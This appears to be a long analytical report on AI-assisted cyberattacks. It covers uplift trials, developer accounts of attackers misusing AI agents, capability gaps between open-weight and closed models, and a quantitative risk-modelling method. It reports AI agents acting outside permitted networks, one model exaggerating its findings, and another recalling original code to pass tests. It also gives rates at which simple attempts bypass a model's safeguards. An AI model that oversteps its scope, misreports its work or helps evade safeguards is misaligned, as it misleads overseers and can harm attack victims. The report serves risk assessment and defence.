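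The records of the trial show that people helped by persisting and by judging which lead to follow, neither of which requires writing an exploit. The agent working alone kept attacking one application and never got beyond it. When one participant's agent stalled on the same application, the participant redirected it to another, and from there it reached the internal network. A second participant's agent reported that it had run out of options, but the participant told it to keep looking, and it found a way in. A third participant accepted a similar report and stopped.

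The 20 participants intervened 1,131 times, or about once every eight and a half minutes each. Someone who has to intervene that often can't supervise a hundred attacks at once, so human attention could become the new bottleneck. Measuring this would require recording how much of a person's time each successful attack takes, as well as how many attacks succeed.

It is unclear how long agents will need this much direction. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (May 2026) reported that people testing the latest cyber models from Anthropic and OpenAI thought the models might still need significant human expertise. No human attacker directed the Zero Energy runs, published in December. Anthropic expects the most dangerous attackers to stand out more for the software they build around a model to link the stages of an attack than for what they ask the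 model to do. If so, trials should compare people who build such software with people who use an off-the-shelf agent.

These comparisons also leave out defenders. In Yu and colleagues' trial, people with the agent took 505 actions outside the permitted networks, compared with 8 by people without AI. Four participants were responsible for most of the 505. A criminal would not be bound by such limits, but a burst of unnecessary scanning could still alert a security team.

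Defenders might have AI too. Tariq, Singh and Baruwal Chhetri (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, studied 58 people doing defensive tasks and found that AI help led to fewer false alarms in phishing detection and fewer missed attacks in intrusion detection. None of the attacker trials gave AI to both sides on the same network, so they can't show how much of the attackers' gain would remain if defenders also had AI.

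## Which attackers use AI, and which models can they get?

Real attackers choose whether to use AI, which model to use and what to do with it, whereas volunteers in a trial are given a model and told what to attack. Most public knowledge of those choices comes from AI developers, who watch for misuse of their own models, and from security firms that investigate break-ins. By late 2026, they had described criminals, state-linked spies and a lone political activist using AI agents against dozens of organisations.

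### How investigators find out

Google Threat Intelligence Group draws on break-ins that its sister company Mandiant investigates, activity on Google's Gemini models, and its own research. Other companies use similar evidence, and each kind has gaps.

| Evidence | What it shows best | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Account activity | What attackers ask a model to do, sometimes before the attack begins | Attackers who use another company's model or run one themselves; often, what happened to the victim |
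| Malware samples | Whether malicious code contacts an AI model or looks as if a model wrote it | AI help that left no trace in the code; whether an attack with it succeeded |
| Breach investigations | What attackers did inside a real network | AI that ran on the attackers' side; victims who never noticed the attack |

Account activity is the most detailed evidence, because the developer can read the attacker's requests and the commands the model issued. But the account may not belong to the attacker. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes several attackers who used stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a model at a customer's expense. Such an attack looks to the developer at first like the customer's own activity.

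Developers also see only the misuse they catch. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, comparing their behaviour with MITRE ATT&CK. Its automated safeguards and human investigators had identified the accounts. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of them, or about 560, had used AI to make offensive tools such as malware. That is probably higher than the share among all attackers who use AI, since a request for malware is easier to spot than a request to translate an email. GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks* (2026) says that Anthropic banned more accounts than these 832 but studied only those it had enough detail about.

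Malware gives firm evidence of AI use when it contacts a language model while running, because an analyst can find the connection in the code. If a model only helped write the program, the analyst has to judge from its style. So in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, Google says only that it "believes" AI helped develop a zero-day exploit that it found criminals had in May 2026. Google also says that finding the exploit early may have prevented a large attack.

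Breach investigators know there was a real victim, but usually have to infer the role of AI. An intruder who issues commands faster than anyone can type is using some kind of automation, but it may not be AI, because attackers used scripts long before they had language models.

The best-supported cases combine several kinds of evidence. For example, one operation in Anthropic's September report attacked travellers through hotel Wi-Fi, and Microsoft's threat researchers had published their own account of that method in July. The attack is therefore well established, but only Anthropic could see how much of the work AI did.

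All these companies have commercial reasons to publish. Security firms sell protection against the attacks they describe, and a developer that catches a spy shows that its model is powerful and that the company watches for misuse. These incentives may affect which cases the companies choose to publish, though they are no reason to think the companies invent cases. Anthropic states that its September cases are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical misuse.

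### Google's findings since January 2025

Google's first large study, in January 2025, covered Gemini users in state-linked groups. The 12,000 instances that Google DeepMind used for its basket of attacks came from the same population. The study found that these groups were getting more done with AI, mostly on familiar tasks such as research, translation and fixing code, but it found no new capabilities. It examined only what people asked Gemini to do, so it couldn't count the groups' victims.

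By November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group was reporting that attackers were using malware that changed its behaviour during an operation with the help of AI, as well as using AI to work more productively. In its account of the last quarter of 2025, the group still described productivity gains in reconnaissance, malware development and social engineering (manipulating people into helping an attack).

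The reports from autumn 2026 are mostly about automation. In September, Google found that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were increasingly using AI to automate attacks and carry out more of them (Townsend, 2026, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*). In November, it described an attack framework that wrote and launched exploits without human input (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*).

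That framework exploited flaws that already had fixes, so it threatens organisations that are slow to install updates. Its builders didn't need the much rarer ability to find a zero-day. A single framework also doesn't show how common the method is. Showing that would require counting the attacks that used it or the groups that copied it.

### Spies, thieves and an activist

Anthropic has published the most detailed cases. The table combines its two best-known reports from 2025 with the main cyber cases from September 2026.

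| Attacker | Targets | What AI did |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal extorting organisations (2025) | At least 17 | Automated nearly every stage and helped set the ransoms |
| Suspected Chinese state-sponsored spies (2025) | About 30, with a few successful break-ins | An estimated 80–90% of the hands-on work |
| Suspected Russian state-linked spies (2026) | More than 20 | Contributed to every stage and rebuilt malware that security products had detected |
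| A Chinese-speaking espionage group (2026) | About 50 | Looked for new flaws around the clock and ran reconnaissance in parallel |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft collective (2026) | About 200 organisations, through one software supplier | Nearly all the work in that theft |
| A Russian-speaking criminal group (2026) | About 30 AI companies in roughly four days | Searched for weaknesses, then tested them |
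| A French-speaking political activist (2026) | 42, with internal access to at least 14 | Ran teams of agents, wrote tools and organised stolen data |

The numbers of targets aren't comparable, because a "target" may be an organisation whose website an agent scanned or one that lost its entire customer database. The Chinese-speaking group's automated work extended to governments in several regions, but the operators focused their own manual work on victims inside China. Only the activist's case has a clear success rate, which is at least one in three, and Anthropic can't know about any victims the activist attacked without Claude.

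In the 2025 extortion case, Anthropic (2025) found that one person had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against hospitals, emergency services and government bodies, among others. Claude made business decisions as well as doing technical work. It chose which data to steal and studied the victims' finances to suggest how much to demand, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025).

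Anthropic estimated the 80–90% figure in its November 2025 report on the espionage campaign, based on activity on the attackers' accounts. It thought that people had stepped in at only four to six important points in each intrusion. Several security researchers doubted that the AI had been so independent, and complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other companies check their own networks for the same attackers. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude had exaggerated its findings and reported stolen passwords that didn't work. The September 2026 report includes indicators for several cases, so outsiders can check more of it.

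Even an accurate percentage would be hard to interpret. An AI that issues 950 of an operation's 1,000 commands has done 95% of the work by one measure, but a person may still have picked the victim and negotiated the ransom. In the 2026 cases, people still mostly chose the targets, reviewed the results and turned stolen data into money. Anthropic also found that a human had directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins, so the degree of automation isn't a good measure of harm.

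The cases in Anthropic's report support the conclusion that an attack now needs fewer people. They give less support to Anthropic's own conclusion that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, or to CyberScoop's summary that AI had removed the skill advantage of state hackers over lone criminals. Neither the suspected Russian spies nor the Chinese-speaking group were beginners. The suspected spies appear to belong to Midnight Blizzard, an established espionage group. Two members of the Chinese-speaking group were computing undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job.

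The case that AI lets people attack with less skill is stronger for the ShinyHunters affiliates. They often gave the AI a general goal, such as finding out what a stolen password gave access to, and let it work out the details of a network they may not have understood. This resembles RAND's test in which Claude Code solved hacking challenges from simple prompts. However, Anthropic doesn't say how well these people could have hacked without AI.

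OpenAI's reports describe less dramatic misuse. The case studies in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) are mostly about scams and covert influence campaigns. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) explains that attackers typically combine AI with ordinary tools such as websites and social media accounts, and may use different models at different points. Four months earlier, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described attackers fitting AI into their existing methods instead of building new methods around it.

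The two companies' findings may differ because their users differ, because they select cases differently, or because attackers changed their methods between February and September. If attackers switch between models, each company also sees only part of an operation. For example, OpenAI might see somebody ask for a phishing email and never learn that another company's agent used the stolen password.

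### Why attackers adopt AI

Lukošiūtė and Swanda expected attackers to adopt AI tools that were cheap, easy to use, good at evading defences or able to reach many victims. All of these advantages appear in the 2026 cases.

The clearest benefit of AI to attackers is that it saves labour. None of Anthropic's September cases depended on an entirely new kind of attack, and the attackers relied on familiar openings such as stolen passwords and outdated software. But some break-ins took only two or three hours, and individuals handled dozens of victims at once. Anthropic argues that AI lowers the cost of an attack while leaving the payoff about the same, which makes less valuable victims worth attacking. The criminals who went after AI companies, for example, found one route that worked, then had AI adapt it slightly for each of about thirty targets.

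AI's unreliability has deterred attackers less than one might expect, because they have found ways to check its work. The criminals who attacked AI companies had possible break-ins retested before accepting them, and the activist's agents checked findings from several models. These checks catch false reports but can't undo an error that alerts the victim.

Fear of exposure should matter a great deal to attackers, especially intelligence agencies. Suppose that using a commercial model saves an attacker $3,000 of work on each operation but creates a 5% chance that the developer will notice and expose the operation. For a criminal who would then have to spend $20,000 on new infrastructure, the expected loss is $1,000, so using the model still pays. For an intelligence agency that would lose an operation worth $1 million, the expected loss is $50,000, far more than the model saves.

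Yet suspected state groups from Russia and China used Claude. The real savings may be far larger than in this example, or the groups may have thought they were unlikely to get caught. More cautious agencies may run models on their own computers, where no AI company would see their activity. Published cases would then mostly involve less careful agencies.

Anthropic points out that thieves can sell stolen API keys, or use them to run attacks at the owner's expense and hide their identity behind the owner's. The activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Criminals have also set up as resellers of cheap access to AI. One group promised customers discounted Claude, secretly gave them a different model, and stole their login details.

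Skill at coordinating AI agents now sets the most dangerous attackers apart. But several of the operations in Anthropic's September report used attack frameworks that anyone can download and that do some of this coordination, so a person who couldn't build such a system might still be able to run one.

An attacker's business model affects what it can do with the extra capacity AI provides. A thief who sells passwords or payment cards in bulk can profit from automation almost immediately, because each additional victim means more to sell. A ransomware gang, however, may need people to negotiate with each victim. The ShinyHunters affiliates had many sources of income, including resale, direct theft and extortion, and one claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from companies it had also broken into. AI is likely to spread more slowly among attackers who already have more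 stolen access than they can turn into money.

These explanations come from studying people who adopted AI. To test them properly, researchers would also need to study similar attackers who tried it and gave up, or never tried it. Data from banned accounts can't provide that comparison. Surveys of underground forums might, although people there have reasons to exaggerate what their tools can do.

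### Restricted, safeguarded and downloadable models

Developers decide who can get a model and on what terms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is generally available, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Developers can also release a model as "open-weight", which means they publish its learned parameters for download.

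| | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Downloadable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Organisations that Anthropic approves | The general public | Anyone with enough computing power |
| How the developer can respond to misuse | Withdraw approval | Block requests and ban accounts | Improve the next model; it can't recall this one |
| Most likely route to misuse | A dishonest approved user, or a thief with an approved user's login | A safeguard that fails, or a harmful request that looks legitimate | Ordinary use by an attacker |

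Criminals have tried to get restricted models. The group that attacked about thirty AI companies tried more than a dozen ways to get a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released, but failed. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on any Fable or Mythos model. That finding doesn't rule out undetected misuse, and it doesn't cover Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2, which came out later.

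Safeguards reduce the probability that an attacker gets help. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested the safeguards on GLM-5.3, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Simple attempts to bypass them succeeded 64% to 100% of the time, but none of the same attempts worked on safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, so an independent repeat of the tests would be useful.

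A safeguard that never fails in a test may still fail sometimes. If it fails in 2% of attempts, an attacker who makes fifty independent attempts has about a 64% chance of getting through at least once. The developer of a hosted model can make this difficult by watching for repeated blocked attempts and closing the account, but this doesn't work against someone who runs a model privately.

GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so running it privately would take about 320 gigabytes of memory even at one byte per parameter, far more than an ordinary laptop has. Many criminals will instead rent computers or use a company that hosts the model, which gives the provider a chance to notice them, though perhaps a small one. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 develop browser exploits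 through commercial providers. No provider's safeguards intervened, though the researchers had described the work as a security exercise.

Z.ai did take some precautions. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that the company delayed releasing the weights by two weeks and let selected security partners test the model in controlled environments. Z.ai argued, according to Baptista and Chen of Reuters, that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, without depending on a few companies. That is a benefit, since a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may never qualify for a restricted model. But two weeks gives those volunteers very little time to fix anything before attackers have the same tool.

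### The assessment of Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, which would let anyone download the model. Two government evaluators, Britain's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it that month before the weights were available. They published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

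They used two tests. ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites, and measures how far the model gets towards a complete exploit. The Last Ones is AISI's simulated attack on a weakly defended company.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits on ExploitBench | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
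| Overall ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | – |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Completed runs of The Last Ones | – | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

Kimi K3 was therefore well behind the best American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, the strongest downloadable model in June. Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. The evaluators had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison is of what the models can do, rather than what a member of the public could get them to do.

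The two tests are relevant to different threat models. A model that can't complete a browser exploit is of limited use for infecting visitors to a website. It may still be useful against a small company with weak internal security. Kimi K3 got through the whole simulated network once, though it couldn't write the most serious kind of browser exploit. The evaluators concluded that the model could attack small, vulnerable company networks by itself if directed to and given initial access.

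With one success in ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The evaluators also called their assessment preliminary, because the way Moonshot AI hosted the model let them run only some of their tests. The Last Ones also has no defenders.

TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot AI later published the weights. The assessment gave defenders advance warning, but neither institute prevented or delayed the release.

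It was also out of date within weeks. GLM-5.3 became available for download in August, and Anthropic tested it on ExploitBench. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 56. Kimi K3 was tested by different people with a different setup and completed none of 41 exploits, but a model with GLM-5.3's 12% success rate would be expected to complete about five of them.

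### How far behind are downloadable models?

Evaluators usually express the gap as a lag, the time between the release of a closed model and the release of a downloadable one that performs about as well.

| Estimate | Downloadable model | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026, single tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026, cyber ranges | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
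| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | The best closed models of early 2026 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December 2026, new cyber ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights in November 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | About 5 months |

AISI's July figures come from its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which used 70 separate tasks and several cyber ranges. The gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months AISI measured in 2025. CAISI (2026) reached the same four-month figure with its own tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index of cyber ability from the research organisation Epoch AI. The latest comparison, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), found that the gap had "broadly held".

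The estimates agree fairly well considering how differently the evaluators produced them. The Decoder reports another estimate, 5.7 months, from Lyptus Research. A lag of around half a year is somewhat longer than the lag in general ability, where downloadable models were four months behind in May, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

If closed models improve faster, downloadable models can stay six months behind them and still become much more capable, and so more dangerous, each half-year. Closed models made some of their largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, and by November downloadable models had passed the level closed models reached that April.

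AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the downloadable models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter than it measured. AISI treats the longer lag on its ranges as weaker evidence than the four-month lag on single tasks, because it has far fewer ranges than tasks.

Recalling code it has seen before can inflate a model's score. In tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from a downloadable model. Irregular also tested whether the model could find flaws planted in open-source programs. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model recalled the original code in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined in that test. Comparing the original code with the altered version makes a planted flaw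 easier to find, but wouldn't help in the same way with a flaw that had always been in the program. Closed models also recall code, so this may affect the estimated lag between downloadable and closed models less than it affects their scores.

An attacker who wants to reach many victims may care as much about a model's price as about its ability. AISI estimated that a full-length run on one of its ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another downloadable model. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far as the other models on The Last Ones. But on tasks that it and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, it cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus. A criminal with many simple tasks might therefore prefer the weaker model even if stronger ones were available.

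### What restricting a model achieves

The lag limits how long a restriction can keep an ability away from attackers. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and offered it only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. By the end of September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that GLM-5.3 had similar abilities. The restriction gave defenders a head start of about five months.

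Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that progress in open-weight models leaves little reason to debate whether to restrict Mythos. That is largely true for any level of ability that a downloadable model has reached, but not for the most capable models, which remain ahead. AISI's December comparison also included its hardest range, which neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed.

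The value of a head start depends on how quickly defenders can use it to fix flaws. Suppose a restriction gives defenders five months before attackers catch up, and a flaw is found on the first day. A software company that takes one month to write a fix and another to get it to customers finishes with three months to spare. A hospital that needs eight months to replace the affected equipment is exposed for three months after attackers catch up. Extending the head start by a month would shorten the hospital's exposure by a month but make no difference to the software company's customers, who would already have the fix.

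Fixing flaws can also help attackers find them. Ament and colleagues gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on all six versions released between mid-September and late October, for about $1,000 of computing each. The Firefox research cost more than $100,000 in total, including building the test environment, so $1,000 is only the cost of repeating the attack once that work is done. The researchers also spent around $100,000 on similar attempts against Chrome, which failed. Still, a programme that produces thousands of fixes will protect users only if they receive the fixes before attackers can study them.

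During the months that Anthropic's September report covers, attackers stole keys to closed models, bought access to them from dubious resellers and tried to reach one that wasn't on sale. This suggests that they didn't regard the downloadable models of the time as good substitutes. But nearly all of that activity came before GLM-5.3's weights were available. If attackers now switch to models they can run themselves, developers will ban fewer accounts and publish fewer cases, even if attacks are increasing.

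## How are capability and attacker behaviour combined in one estimate?

In two papers from December 2025, SaferAI made one of the first attempts to combine test scores and attacker behaviour into a single figure for expected harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a general method. In their cyber report, Murray and colleagues apply it to nine kinds of attack. For each, they estimate the yearly dollar loss with no AI, with the best AI of October 2025, and with a hypothetical AI that has mastered two hacking benchmarks.

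They object that AI companies set limits on capability without measuring risk, so nobody can tell whether the companies' protections reduce the risk enough. A company could compare a dollar estimate with a limit on acceptable harm. A dollar estimate is also easier to prove wrong than a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase risk, which is consistent with almost any outcome. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in losses and losses barely change, its builders know they have to revise it.

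### Six steps and a formula

The method has six steps:

1. Choose a set of representative scenarios.
2. Break each scenario into factors that a specialist can estimate.
3. Estimate every factor for a world in which attackers get no meaningful help from AI.
4. Choose key risk indicators, which are measurable quantities, such as benchmark scores, that help in estimating AI's effect on those factors.
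5. Ask experts what each factor would be if attackers had an AI with a given score.
6. Combine the answers, including the experts' uncertainty, into an estimate of total harm.

Expected annual harm is the number of actors, times attempts per actor per year, times the chance that every required tactic succeeds, times damage per successful attack. The chance that every tactic succeeds is the product of the chances for each MITRE ATT&CK tactic, given that the attacker has already succeeded at the one before it.

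Murray and colleagues include a tactic only if failing at it would end the attack. They also avoid counting the same failure twice. For example, hiding from defenders matters at nearly every stage, so in some scenarios they account for it in the other tactics' probabilities of success instead of giving it a separate probability. When an attacker can try two independent methods, A and B, and needs only one to work, the probability of success is P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B). Two methods with a 50% chance each therefore give a combined chance of 75%.

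They decided against mapping every possible path through one typical company network, a common approach in security, because no single network is typical of a whole class of victims. Experts would also have had to estimate far too many numbers with hardly any data.

### The nine scenarios

Murray and colleagues combined RAND's five levels of operational capacity with published lists of targets and attack types, which gave 560 possible scenarios. They kept those that were realistic, had been common in the past and seemed likely to show some effect of AI, and removed near-duplicates. Four cybersecurity experts helped them revise the list several times.

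| | Attacker | Target | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OC1 amateur | Small or medium-sized company, or regional bank | Phishing, then changing the payment details on a real invoice |
| 2 | OC2, one to three people | Organisation with sensitive data, such as a clinic or law firm | Bought passwords, data theft and a threat to publish |
| 3 | OC2, one to three people | Small or medium-sized company | Phishing that installs password-stealing software, then sale of the passwords |
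| 4 | OC3 criminal group | Bank, retailer, telecoms or internet company | Flood of traffic, sometimes with a ransom demand |
| 5 | OC3 criminal group | Small company | Flaw in an exposed program, then theft and encryption of files |
| 6 | OC3 criminal group | Large company | The same as in scenario 5 |
| 7 | OC4 state-level group | Regional electricity company | From the office network into the control systems, causing local outages |
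| 8 | OC4 state-level group | Electricity company serving several US states | The same as in scenario 7, cutting off about a million customers |
| 9 | OC5 state operation | Major defence contractor | Malware that keeps rewriting itself, then theft of designs |

Choosing scenarios that were common in the past favours attacks that don't need AI. Murray and colleagues recognised this, but expected new kinds of attack to make up only a small part of the risk over the following 12 months. Their formula also can't handle an attack that never happens today. If no amateur currently attacks uranium plants, the baseline number of actors is zero, and multiplying it by any factor for AI's effect still gives zero, so somebody would have to guess the new number without a baseline.

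The nine totals also don't add up to the world's cyber risk, because each scenario had to be narrow enough for an expert to picture, and together they leave out a great deal. In scenario 3, most of the harm comes later, when buyers use the stolen passwords. Murray and colleagues assumed that the buyers would use them for ransomware and estimated that part only roughly.

### Ransomware against a small firm

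Murray and colleagues published the baseline for scenario 5 as a worked example. The attacker is an "affiliate", a group that breaks into companies itself but rents its ransomware from a larger criminal business, typically for a share of each ransom. The group has about ten people and around $1 million, and it hopes for about $100,000 per victim. The victims have 75 to 250 employees, $10 million to $50 million in revenue and reasonable basic security.

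Murray and colleagues had no direct count of such groups, so they started with an assumed 700 affiliates of eight ransomware businesses and narrowed the number down:

- About 200 of the affiliates are ten-person groups at OC3.
- 80 of those groups attack firms of this size.
- 32 of the 80 both steal and encrypt files.
- About 10 of the 32 get in by exploiting a flaw in an exposed program.

Their range of 1 to 40 groups may still be too narrow. They believed about 80 ransomware businesses were operating but counted the affiliates of only eight. They also assumed that 40% of the groups both steal and encrypt data. That figure is for ransomware attacks in general, but they argue that OC3 groups are more likely than weaker attackers to do both.

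Murray and colleagues estimated the number of attempts each group makes a year in several ways. One estimate was based on working time. Half of attempts might fail after a day's work, a quarter might fail after five days, and a quarter might take ten days, which averages just over four days. Six people could then make about six attempts a week, which Murray and colleagues halved to allow for delays and coordination, giving about 150 a year. Records of past victims suggest 350, and a group that needs a ransom every month to stay motivated would have to make 400. They settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500, giving most weight to the estimate from working time.

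The figure of 350 is based partly on the number of victims per affiliate of LockBit, once the most active ransomware business. Murray and colleagues treat each affiliate as one person and multiply the number of victims by ten to get a figure for a group. This is inconsistent, because elsewhere in the same risk model an affiliate is already a group of ten.

The chances for each tactic come from security companies' statistics, government advisories and judgement. The ranges run from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

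| Tactic | Most likely chance | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Initial Access | 60% | 25–90% |
| Execution | 50% | 20–90% |
| Privilege Escalation | 70% | 25–90% |
| Discovery | 85% | 70–95% |
| Lateral Movement | 65% | 50–80% |
| Collection | 90% | 75–95% |
| Command and Control | 90% | 80–100% |
| Exfiltration | 85% | 70–90% |
| Impact: encrypting the files | 80% | 60–90% |
| Impact: getting the victim to pay | 30% | 15–50% |

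The table leaves out the two preparation tactics, Reconnaissance and Resource Development. Murray and colleagues give both a 100% chance of success, because an attempt starts only once the group has found a vulnerable firm and obtained its tools. A group that is bad at preparation therefore makes fewer attempts. Execution has the widest range because it depends on whether the firm has software that detects malicious code and someone who responds to the alerts. Lateral Movement is most likely to fail at a firm with an isolated backup.

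Multiplying the most likely values gives a 6.4% chance that an attempt encrypts the victim's files, and a 1.9% chance that the victim also pays. Ten groups each making 200 attempts a year would carry out about 128 successful attacks and collect about 38 ransoms. These figures only show how the parts fit together, because multiplying the most likely values doesn't give the average outcome.

They also imply that each group would collect fewer than four ransoms a year, whereas the figure of 400 attempts was based on a group needing twelve. The calculations behind both 350 and 400 also used a 10% chance of technical success, which is higher than the table implies. The groups may attack more than 200 times a year, succeed more often, or need less money. Published data aren't enough to tell which, because attackers rarely reveal their failures and many victims don't disclose attacks.

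The last factor, damage per success, consists of the ransom and the cost of recovery. Ransoms change quickly. Murray and colleagues' notes on LockBit give an average of about $53,000 per American attack between 2020 and 2023, and payouts to affiliates of about $30,000 in 2024 and $5,000 in 2025, after police had disrupted the business. A baseline that relies on several years of data can therefore be out of date by the time it is published.

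An outside expert reviewed each baseline. To test this review, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This shows that the reviewer read carefully and could spot a bad number, but reviewers who see a finished estimate may still accept a plausible one they wouldn't have reached themselves.

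### From a test score to an attack

To estimate what AI adds, Murray and colleagues needed to measure its capability. They considered uplift trials and incident reports but preferred benchmarks, which are cheap to repeat on each new AI model. Most of the 24 cyber benchmarks they examined relied on multiple-choice questions or on another AI to mark the answers. They chose Cybench, which uses hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses flaws found in real software.

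The researchers linked each factor to one of two benchmarks. BountyBench is generally used for factors that involve exploiting flaws in working systems, and Cybench for those that involve cryptography or using tools creatively. The experts then estimated the chance that a criminal group with full access to an AI would succeed at a certain tactic, if a given task were the hardest that the AI could solve reliably (more than nine times in ten). Repeating the estimate for harder and harder tasks produces a curve that relates test performance to risk. Anyone can then test a new AI model and read the estimated harm off the curve without going back to the experts.

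The method assumes that an AI which solves one task can also solve every easier one, but real models don't always do so. Murray and colleagues ranked 47 BountyBench tasks from easiest to hardest, using an AI to do most of the ranking. The best agent they knew of had found the flaws in five of them, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. To turn this into a single level, they added the ranks, which gives 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including the 15th would take the total past 113. They therefore treated the agent as able to do only the 14 easiest tasks.

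This credits the agent with a dozen easy tasks that it hadn't solved and ignores three hard ones that it had. One difficult flaw may be worth more to an attacker than a dozen simple ones. The nine human experts had seen only five of the tasks, so Murray and colleagues had to use the one near the agent's level to represent it. They rank that task 13th in one place and 16th in another, which is just over the limit.

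For Cybench, Murray and colleagues used the results of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had solved 20 tasks. Three ways of converting those results gave nearly the same level, so the choice mattered little here. A bigger problem is that they wanted benchmarks the best AI hadn't mastered, and by early 2026 the strongest models were solving nearly all of Cybench. For the factors linked to Cybench, the AI that was "hypothetical" in December 2025 existed within months, and the curve doesn't extend beyond it.

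### What nine experts expected

Human experts estimated the effect of AI only for Scenario 5. Murray and colleagues approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The study used a modified Delphi process, in which experts estimate separately, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. For every question, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. Experienced forecasters led the discussion.

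Ten factors and five levels of AI meant 50 sets of answers per expert in each round. To keep the number down, Murray and colleagues didn't ask about tactics that already succeeded at least 85% of the time. The table gives the main arguments from the discussion.

| Factor | Why AI might raise it | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | Existing groups could switch to this kind of attack, and newcomers could manage without renting ransomware | Joining a ransomware business takes more than skill; LockBit asked for a deposit of one bitcoin |
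| Attempts per group | AI could take over the slowest technical work | More attacks could attract unwelcome attention |
| Initial Access | An AI that solves the harder tasks can exploit the kind of flaw that lets these groups in | An AI that solves only the easier tasks would hardly help |
| Lateral Movement | AI could automate hours of trial and error | Trial and error can set off alarms, and skilled people are already good at this |
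| Getting the victim to pay | AI could find more damaging data and write more persuasively | Payment often depends on company policy, and police have professional negotiators |
| Cost of recovery | Attackers who get further into a network do more damage | Small firms have few internal barriers, so attackers already reach most of the network |

Several experts thought AI would help the weaker OC3 groups more than the stronger ones. That makes the average hard to estimate, because the weaker groups may carry out fewer of the attacks.

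The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of groups or the damage, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the imagined AI became more capable. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. A tactic that already works 80% of the time can improve by a quarter at most, whereas the number of groups could double or rise tenfold. But it still means that the experts agreed least about the factors that could grow the most.

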